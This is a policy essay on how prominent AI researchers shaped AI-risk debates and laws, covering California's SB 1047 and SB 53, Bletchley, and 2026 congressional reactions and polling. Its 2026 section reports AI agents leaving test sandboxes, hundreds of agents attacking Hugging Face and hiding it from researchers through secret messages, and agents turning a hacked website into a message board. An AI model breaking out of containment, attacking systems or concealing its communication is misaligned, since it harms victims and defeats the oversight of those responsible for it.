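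On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Doom, Inc* (Brownell, 2023) describes how another non-profit, the Future of Life Institute, helped recruit signatories with an email headed "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei" (Dario Amodei runs Anthropic). One recipient, the retired researcher Ramón Brena, had signed the March letter out of concern for jobs and personal data, but declined this time because he thought talk of extinction had little basis in science. Both non-profits had received money from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, though the institute said it had received none since 2020. The funding shows that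 the campaign was organised, but has no bearing on whether its claim was true.

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, disagreed. He thought some technology leaders were sincerely worried about extinction but exaggerating the danger, partly because they wrongly believed that superhuman AI was close and would resemble current language models. According to VentureBeat, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's main neural-network group, went further and accused large companies of lying about the risk to bring in rules that would hurt their competitors. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machines that learn by trial and error, refused to sign the March letter. He told Brownell that he had looked for an argument in the books on AI risk and found only attempts to generate fear.

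LeCun worked for a company that gave its models away and would have suffered from restrictions on doing so, while Hinton and Bengio had no such employer. But money doesn't easily explain Sutton's refusal, and LeCun's view of language models was a technical opinion he could have held at any employer. The three prizewinners knew the same mathematics but disagreed about what future systems would be like and how people would use them. Their prize was not evidence of skill at forecasting either one.

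### From the statements to Bletchley

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in declaring that the most capable models might cause serious, even catastrophic, harm.

The founders' statements came at the right time to have influenced Britain's decision to hold a summit, but so did other events. The British government had announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models in April. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint statement mentioned existential threats. The 22-word statement came out six days later. The next day Sunak assured the public that the government was looking carefully at the reported risk, and on 7 June he announced the summit. Transformer, a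 newsletter on AI policy, later noted that many people credited a civil servant, Nitarshan Rajkumar, with prompting the British response. The founders' statements probably made it easier for Sunak to put extreme risks at the centre of a summit, but Britain would very likely have done something about advanced AI that year without them.

The evidence is better for what came out of the summit. Governments there commissioned a scientific report on advanced AI, chaired by Bengio. The full report appeared in January 2025, with 96 contributing experts and an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Few others had Bengio's standing with both researchers and ministers, though someone else could have chaired it. At the summit, Canada's innovation minister cited the appointment as proof of Canada's leadership.

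The International AI Safety Report was much more guarded than the statement Bengio had signed. It found clear evidence of harm from scams, biased systems and sexual images made without consent. It found incomplete but growing evidence on the risks of AI-assisted biological attacks, large-scale job losses and loss of human control. Some experts thought the more extreme dangers were decades away, while others thought they might arrive within months. The report also described an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may waste effort on the wrong measures if they act early and may be too late if they wait for proof.

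### What SB 1047 required

California is a better test of the founders' influence because they were divided over a single bill in the state where many leading AI companies are based. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement. This links the statement to the bill, though more through an organisation and its staff than through anything Hinton or Bengio did.

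The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. It also covered anyone who adapted such a model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ further operations at a cost above $10 million. In June 2024 a RAND researcher said no existing system would qualify.

The bill was about two kinds of "critical harm". One was mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other was mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, caused either by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or by a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be serious crimes if a person did them. Harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere did not count.

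Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan that included tests for dangerous abilities. Before release, the developer had to run the tests and take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and could not punish employees who went to the authorities. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation.

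### Fei-Fei Li against Hinton and Bengio

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, whom newspapers call the "godmother of AI", led the creation of ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs. In 2012 a neural network built by Hinton and two of his students won a contest based on ImageNet by a wide margin, which persuaded much of the field to adopt neural networks.

In *California's well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem*, a Fortune opinion piece published on 6 August 2024, Li (2024) made four main objections. She argued that the bill would make developers liable for misuse they could not foresee. She thought its compulsory "kill switch" would scare programmers away from open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, because the models they built on might be shut down. She warned that university research, which depends on such models, would suffer. She also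 said the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes. Unlike LeCun, she never called catastrophic risks unreal. She objected to the bill's remedy and offered to help Wiener write a better one.

The next day Hinton and Bengio sent a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of both chambers. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, also signed it. They called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation" (Pillay and Booth, 2024, *Renowned Experts Pen Support for California’s Landmark AI Safety Bill*). They pointed out that it required no licence and that companies would assess their own risks. They argued that the risks were probable and large enough to justify testing and sensible precautions, a fairly modest claim that a person could accept while thinking extinction very unlikely.

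A week later, Bengio replied directly to Li in *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Bengio, 2024). He praised the bill for relying on companies' own assessments, then wrote that society could not let corporations "grade their own homework". The two points are in some tension, although the final bill did require outside audits.

Li was wrong about the kill switch. The bill defined a shutdown as covering only training and models "controlled by a developer", so nobody had to be able to disable a copy that a student had downloaded. Wiener had added that limit before her article appeared, and the Carnegie Endowment reports that he presented it as an answer to the open-source community's concerns. Her argument about universities was also weak, since she acknowledged that academic models fell below the threshold, and the bill included a plan for CalCompute, a public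 computing cluster that researchers could use.

Li's point about liability was stronger. Developers had to take reasonable care over modified copies of their models as well as the originals, but a company can't control what others do with a model once it has published it. Bengio himself wrote that compliance would not be a trivial box-ticking exercise for open models much more advanced than those of 2024. He thought that burden was justified and Li did not, a disagreement about values as much as about the technology. Legislators softened the duty in mid-August, after Li's article, from giving "reasonable assurance" of safety to taking "reasonable care".

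Li's article did not mention that she had also founded a company, World Labs. Transformer reported at the time that its investors, who had put in $100 million, included Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm leading the campaign against the bill. The company had raised $230 million by late September, according to *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024). Fortune should have told its readers about the company and its investor. World Labs was probably too small for the bill to affect it soon, which limited Li's direct financial interest but not her investor's. Fortune did disclose, in a note on Bengio's article, that Wiener's office had facilitated the piece.

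### Who cited whom, and why Newsom vetoed the bill

Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House of Representatives, came out against SB 1047 on 16 August. In *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), she called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed" and referred readers to Li, whom she described as "viewed as California's top AI academic and researcher". Some reporters suspected another motive, because Wiener might run against Pelosi's daughter for Pelosi's seat. Pelosi told KQED that her position had nothing to do with elections.

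Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, had written to Wiener on 7 August, a day after Li's article, so she had probably already made up her mind. But on 15 August she and seven other California Democrats sent Newsom a letter that cited the article prominently, according to Lovely's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*. In a further letter on 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) credited their committee's staff and cited the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Deborah Raji, both better known for work on AI's present failings than for defending the industry. They argued that safety testing was too undeveloped to support such a strict law and that the bill concentrated on "speculative misuse", and pointed out that California could not keep out an open model released in another state. Lofgren's largest donor was Google, which opposed the bill, according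 to Transformer.

Wiener cited Hinton and Bengio just as readily. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, describes them as the two most cited AI researchers of all time. Politicians on each side could therefore cite a founder, and a voter who tried to defer to the pioneers would have learned only that they disagreed.

The legislature passed the bill at the end of August. The state senate had already approved an earlier version in May, before the founders' letter. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He had three main objections:

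- Smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered, so it could give the public a false sense of security.
- The rules applied to a large model even when people used it for basic tasks, and took no account of whether the setting was risky.
- The bill did not rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do and where they were heading.

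Wiener complained that Newsom's first two objections amounted to saying the bill went both too far and not far enough. The objections are consistent if Newsom wanted rules based on how people use a model, but such rules would do little about a model that is dangerous no matter who uses it.

In his veto message, Newsom names no founder and leaves out Li's arguments about open-source software and universities. Like her, he objects to a threshold based on size, but his demand for evidence is closer to Lofgren and Eshoo's letter. OpenAI, Google, Mozilla and eight of the state's Democrats in Congress had also urged a veto, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). Under that much pressure, Newsom would probably have vetoed the bill even without Li's writing, but she made opposition respectable for politicians who did not want to appear to side with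 the industry. On the day of the veto, he announced that she would help lead a group of experts to advise on new rules, which let him promise another safety law when he rejected this one.

### The working group's report and SB 53

Li led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Chayes, a computing dean at the University of California, Berkeley. When the group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), appeared in June 2025, the Office of the Governor of California (2025) introduced Li as the "godmother of AI". The report's main drafters were two less famous researchers, Bommasani and Singer.

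The report did not support SB 1047 or any other bill, but it rejected one of the main arguments against acting. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that evidence includes modelling, history and scientific reasoning as well as past harms. They noted that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode. They called thresholds imperfect but necessary, whereas Li had called SB 1047's thresholds arbitrary. They also found that the evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown since the veto. One OpenAI model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test, and Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help people make weapons.

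The group took its account of the technology's abilities and dangers directly from the international report that Bengio had chaired. Bengio and Lessig reviewed a draft, as did Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. The founders who had argued about SB 1047 in newspapers contributed to the same document ten months later. Li may have changed her mind, or she may have wanted something like this all along, since her article had called for legislation.

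Wiener was already sponsoring a new bill, SB 53, and in July 2025 he expanded it to include the group's main recommendations on transparency. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill quoted the passage on the evidence dilemma from Bengio's report. This is some of the best evidence that a founder's work influenced AI law, because the same argument appears in an international report, in the advice given to the governor and in the papers legislators used. The state senate passed SB 53 by 29 to 8 in the final vote on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

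| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Written before training and published with redactions | Published and reviewed every year |
| Ability to shut down | Compulsory for models the developer controls | No requirement |
| Dangerous models | Ban on release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban, but published risk assessments |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | No requirement |
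| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, mainly for staff who handle safety risks |
| Largest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| CalCompute | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 therefore requires companies to describe truthfully what they are doing about catastrophic risks, but mostly lets them decide what to do. Senator Scott Wiener's office stressed in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision* that the bill created no new liability for harm; liability had been Li's first objection. Developers must also report to the state on catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, and disclose cases where a model deceives them about its safety controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The Center for AI Safety, which had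 wanted SB 1047, described the new bill as a weaker sequel in *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Anthropic endorsed the bill before Newsom signed it, and Russell also supported it. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

SB 53 also kept a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the kind of rule Newsom had criticised a year earlier. The threshold had probably not mattered most to him. The new bill dropped the liability and the limits on release that companies had fought hardest, and it had the backing of experts he had chosen.

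### Did the famous warnings crowd out present harms?

Margaret Mitchell, who had helped lead Google's AI ethics team, objected to Hinton's warning within days of his departure. She said he was skipping over discrimination, hate speech and pornography made without women's consent "to worry about something farther off". She was also upset that he had not spoken up in 2020, when her colleague Timnit Gebru left Google in a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models. Google dismissed Mitchell a few months later.

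Bengio replied that the short-term and long-term dangers were both serious. He had some credibility on this, having warned for years about job losses, automated weapons and biased data. His international report covered present harms at length and found stronger evidence for several of them than for loss of control.

California's record also suggests that concern about catastrophe left time for other AI issues. In the month before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed 17 other AI bills, including measures on election deepfakes and on watermarks for AI-generated content. Nobody knows how many more would have passed if SB 1047 had taken up less attention, and the number of bills is a poor measure of how strict they were.

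Mitchell's complaint about who gets heard is harder to answer. She and Gebru had studied language models before companies sold them widely, and both lost their positions at Google after raising concerns, so they suffered more for their warnings than Hinton did for his. Hinton, who had the prize and the nickname, drew far more attention from governments for a much less certain danger.

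## Artificial intelligence, September to December 2026: company insiders, Hinton and Congress

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher little known outside the industry, resigned from Anthropic and warned on X that AI might kill everyone. The post had more than 100 million views within days, and members of both parties in Congress demanded action. Hinton, who had a Turing Award and had won a Nobel Prize in 2024, had been giving similar warnings for over three years. Coxon was not a founding researcher, so the episode helps test how much a founder's standing matters.

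### The break-ins

AI agents are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Companies test them in a "sandbox", a closed environment meant to keep them out of other people's systems. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had left test environments and entered real computer systems without permission, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Both companies paused some tests while they added monitoring.

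The best-known case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had told its agents to work out how to exploit a software flaw. In July hundreds of them coordinated an attack on Hugging Face and hid this from the researchers, as Ma (2026) recounts in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Senator Bernie Sanders's office said that more than 1,000 agents were involved and that they exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages. It added that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

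On 4 September Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had also hacked a German website in May and turned it into a message board for one another. OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Transformer's *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026) covered the story that day and noted that OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, which was much harder to monitor than its predecessors. Irwin thought politicians were focused on other things. The Senate was in recess until 14 September.

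### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses people at almost everything. The fear is that a model able to improve itself would reach that level too quickly for anyone to control it. Coxon said the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives softened their language in public.

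He was more measured in an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected that the pressure to race would make companies skip steps.

That night Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Two more Anthropic safety researchers supported Coxon's account, and one of them, Joe Benton, called it "broadly accurate".

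Coxon's "by the end of the decade" means about 2030, while Hubinger's "within the next decade" runs to 2036. Hubinger confirmed that people inside Anthropic took the risk of extinction seriously, but he did not support Coxon's earlier date. His figure was also no higher than Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20%.

### The reaction in both parties

Mark Kelly, a Democratic senator from Arizona, said Washington needed to "wake up". Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special House session on AI, according to Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026). Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister proposed a treaty on superintelligence.

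Several proposals were already before Congress. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. In the House, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had a bipartisan bill requiring a "kill switch" that a person could activate. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, says the warnings revived such bills.

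Politicians' letters give some idea of what moved them. Hawley and Blumenthal told congressional leaders that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any doubt about the damage agents could do. The privacy association IAPP reported that Hawley also called OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face test "reckless". Sanders pointed senators to both Coxon's post and the incident. The break-ins seem to have been the stronger argument, at least for Hawley and Blumenthal.

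There was agreement that Congress should act, but not on what it should do. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties had been drafting a safety bill that they hoped to introduce in mid-September. OpenAI was the most supportive of the talks in Cruz's committee. Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026). By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that the senators could introduce anything before the November election.

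### Trump, Johnson and LeCun

President Trump said on 10 September that he was not worried about AI causing human extinction. Four days later he wrote on his social network, Truth Social, that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was a "HOAX", and compared it to his own impeachments. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy. He meant this as a reason to distrust them, but it could equally be a reason to take them seriously, since they would be arguing against their own interest if they wanted rules that strict.

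The administration had already issued an executive order on 2 June that let the government review powerful new models for national security risks for up to 30 days before release. Companies took part voluntarily, and in early August the administration announced that it had finished the framework for the reviews but did not disclose its contents, according to Fortune (2026).

Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, told CNN on 13 September that Congress should "not smother American innovation". He signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the election. Because he controlled the House's schedule, he could effectively block legislation whatever other members thought of Coxon. At the end of the month Johnson joined Trump and technology executives including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg at the White House, where he promised "steady hands"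 but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

Trump and Johnson could have cited LeCun, a founder who still rejected the danger. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, published in May, he called extinction fears wrong and "extremely destructive", and said they were making some high school students depressed. He advised people to ignore the heads of AI companies, who he said had "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". He said current systems were still not very good at reasoning and would not lead to human-level AI for quite a while.

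LeCun had left Meta by then and was executive chairman of AMI Labs, which builds systems meant to overcome the reasoning limits he sees in today's models. He therefore had a commercial interest in saying that rival designs had reached a dead end, though he had said so for years. He also spoke before the Hugging Face attack, which showed that hundreds of agents could find a way into another company's systems and conceal it. That is hard to reconcile with his low opinion of their reasoning. His point about executives' interests applies much less to Hinton, or to a researcher who has just resigned.

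### Hinton's briefing and the Sanders bill

Sanders, a left-wing independent from Vermont, wrote to his fellow senators the day after Coxon's post to invite them to a private, bipartisan briefing. Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, lists three speakers:

- Hinton
- Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute
- Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face attack

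No company was on the programme, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

After the briefing on 16 September, Hinton told reporters that Congress might have only a year left to impose safety measures. Unlike in 2023, he had a specific proposal, that the government have independent evaluators test models. He compared this to the Food and Drug Administration's safety checks on medicines, and later told The Atlantic that the comparison had resonated with the senators. This was his own impression of a closed meeting, and no vote or bill shows that he changed anyone's mind. He also said that regulation should work like a car's steering wheel, not its brakes.

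That same week, a Republican senator tried to fast-track a bill that would let the government shut down a dangerous AI system, but one other Republican objected, which stopped it. Hinton told CNN that a kill switch, the most popular remedy, would not work in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026).

On 23 September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). As outlined, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid anyone to develop or deploy systems that surpass human intelligence, could overthrow a government, or have dangerous abilities such as subverting a command to shut down. It would also pause advanced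 AI development until the new agency had written safety rules. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, including the ability to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks, according to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Sanders's office. People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

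The ban goes much further than anything in California's SB 1047. The ban's definitions would also be hard to apply, because there is no agreed test for when a system surpasses human intelligence, and some existing agents might already count as able to subvert human commands.

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, so his resignation did not cause it. They cited the summer's break-ins. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The resignation is more likely to have influenced the briefing, because Sanders used it in his invitation, but Sanders was already campaigning for a pause and might well have held the briefing anyway.

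### What had become law by December

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December. Transformer, in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), described three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they demand of companies:

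- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models against third parties. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

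The second and third of these are stricter in some respects than SB 1047, which did not require approval before release. In Kingdon's terms, Congress had a visible problem and several worked-out proposals, but the president and the speaker withheld the political will. The alarm of September had clearly produced no more than a set of proposals, some of them already under way before it. California's SB 53, which drew far less public attention, was already in force.

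China's public statements moved in the opposite direction from Trump's. In his "hoax" post, Trump had written that President Xi Jinping would do nothing to stand in AI's way. On 3 November China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (November 2026). The same month an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, I. J. Good's idea from 1965, could even threaten human survival (*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, November 2026).

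Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026). The essay has no legal force, and there is no good evidence that Hinton or any other founding researcher influenced it. But it weakens the argument that American rules would be pointless because China does not take the danger seriously.

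### Why Coxon drew more attention than Hinton

View counts exaggerate the contrast between the two men. X counts how often it shows a post, so 100 million views come from far fewer people, and Hinton's 2023 warning spread mainly through newspapers and television. It is fairer to compare Coxon with others who resigned and posted on X. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports 6.1 million views for Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 with a very similar complaint. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that the world was "in peril", got about 1 million in two days.

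The break-ins are one likely reason for the difference. When Hinton left Google, he was describing something no AI system had done, whereas by September 2026 people could read about agents doing things that would be crimes if a person did them. But the break-ins alone had not been enough. In July, after news of an escape from OpenAI's sandbox, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. The letter had far less effect, perhaps because its wording was mild and nobody had quit.

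Coxon's inside knowledge made him credible, though he revealed very little of it. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon gave no documents, examples of wrongdoing or proposed legislation. Coxon did suggest a pause and international coordination, but Forlini was right that he left officials with little they could act on. Leike and Sharma were insiders too, but Hubinger's reply was more unusual because a senior researcher still at Anthropic publicly agreed with the warning instead of letting the company play it down.

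In PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), Amrith Ramkumar of The Wall Street Journal put most weight on Coxon's resignation itself. Coxon left after four months, two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. But the post already had more than 115 million views when Axios reported this on 9 September, so the lost shares cannot explain why it first spread. Hinton, Leike and Sharma had also resigned.

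Lichtenberg cites polls in which opinion on data centres, the buildings that house AI computers, shifted from an even split to majority opposition in February and March 2026. Most of that opposition concerned electricity bills and local disruption rather than extinction, but people who already resented the industry may have been more willing to believe warnings about extinction.

Luck probably played a part too. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein use the term "availability cascade" to describe how a claim comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. Once enough people have shared a post, others share it because they keep seeing it. A cascade can spread true and false claims equally easily, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that he was right.

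Sharma is the most useful comparison, because he left the same company with a similar warning seven months earlier. By September the break-ins had happened, the public mood had soured further and a senior colleague was willing to agree with Coxon. One case is not enough to separate these causes, but all three explain the difference better than Coxon's credentials or his sacrifice. Hinton's standing still mattered at the next stage, when Sanders used the public attention Coxon had drawn to bring senators to hear Hinton.

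### Were the warnings marketing?

Anthropic was weeks away from going public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or a deliberate attempt to advertise through fear. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, had long accused Anthropic of using frightening claims to promote its models and win favorable rules.

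The accusation fits Coxon badly. He gave up his shares in Anthropic and told Axios that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up" its valuation. He still held shares in OpenAI, but in his post he accused OpenAI of the same recklessness.

A commercial motive is harder to rule out for Hubinger, who still worked for a company that markets itself as more careful than its competitors. But telling investors that the company does not know how to control what it is trying to build would be an odd way to attract them. Similar estimates had also circulated for years before the share sale, including some from Hinton, who had left the industry.

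The companies' lobbying warrants the most suspicion, since even executives who sincerely fear AI may prefer weak rules. Executives publicly called for regulation in September, as PBS News reported in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), but OpenAI favoured the Senate talks that critics thought would leave companies to police themselves.

The writer Cal Newport made a different criticism in his essay *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (Newport). His criticism is stronger if Hubinger was sincere, because then Anthropic's staff were building something they thought might kill everyone. Coxon said fear of rivals helped them justify it. He told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China" inside the company.

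## What surveys and experiments show about public reception

Three weeks after Coxon resigned, 73% of Americans said they were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A single poll can show how many people agree with a warning, but not whether the warning changed their minds or whether it mattered who gave it. Some people may have already believed it, and others may have found the argument persuasive regardless of who made it.

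### How many people agree

Some polls have reused the exact wording of the 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it in July 2023. Among 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, about 40% did. Another American survey from 2023 found that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. When the same researchers asked a new sample to explain their answers, 36% of those who disagreed said other problems mattered more, and only 23% said AI would not cause extinction. Agreement is just as hard to interpret, because the statement gives no probability and someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can still agree with it.

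Polls that ask how likely AI is to cause human extinction give inconsistent results. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that in October 2025, 53% of 1,770 adults told YouGov that AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that around the start of June 2026, only 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought human extinction from AI was likely. Concern is unlikely to have halved in eight months. The two polls sampled different groups and used different wording, so they don't form a trend.

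Questions about concern are even harder to compare, because a person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% may reasonably be very concerned. In March 2026, 41% of Americans were concerned that a technology of any kind would end the human race, according to YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*. Quinnipiac's figure for AI in September was much higher, at 73%, but Quinnipiac asked about a potential threat to survival, which is a much weaker claim.

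Poll results are more consistent on what people want done. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that in late September 64% of adults held that view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. Given four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose having companies stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. By the end of October, more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence at all, according to Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*.

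Agreement on this scale put less pressure on Congress than one might expect, probably because few people vote on the issue. In Jain's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. Extinction may also be a poor theme for mobilising people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a study that campaign groups helped to write, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk mobilised them least.

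### Did the warnings change anyone's mind?

Public worry can rise after a famous warning for reasons other than the warning. In September 2026, for example, the break-ins and resentment of data centres could also have increased worry. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, had already reported in August that Americans had grown more concerned over several years and that young adults' concern was still climbing, largely over jobs. Any estimate of the September warnings' effect would have to account for both these other causes and the earlier trend.

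General opinion of AI may not even have changed. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from the university's March poll. Because the question was about daily life, people could have become more afraid of extinction without changing their answer. But if the warnings had transformed how Americans see AI, that percentage should have risen somewhat.

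Longer trends are also hard to attribute to researchers' warnings. From 2023 to 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Hinton's warnings were available to both groups, so something else, probably party politics, must help explain why concern rose only among liberals.

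Kestin and Soares got closer to measuring persuasion by questioning the same people twice. Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about AI, and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On 11 March 2026 he gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, people estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, assuming companies went largely unimpeded, by choosing one of seven ranges.

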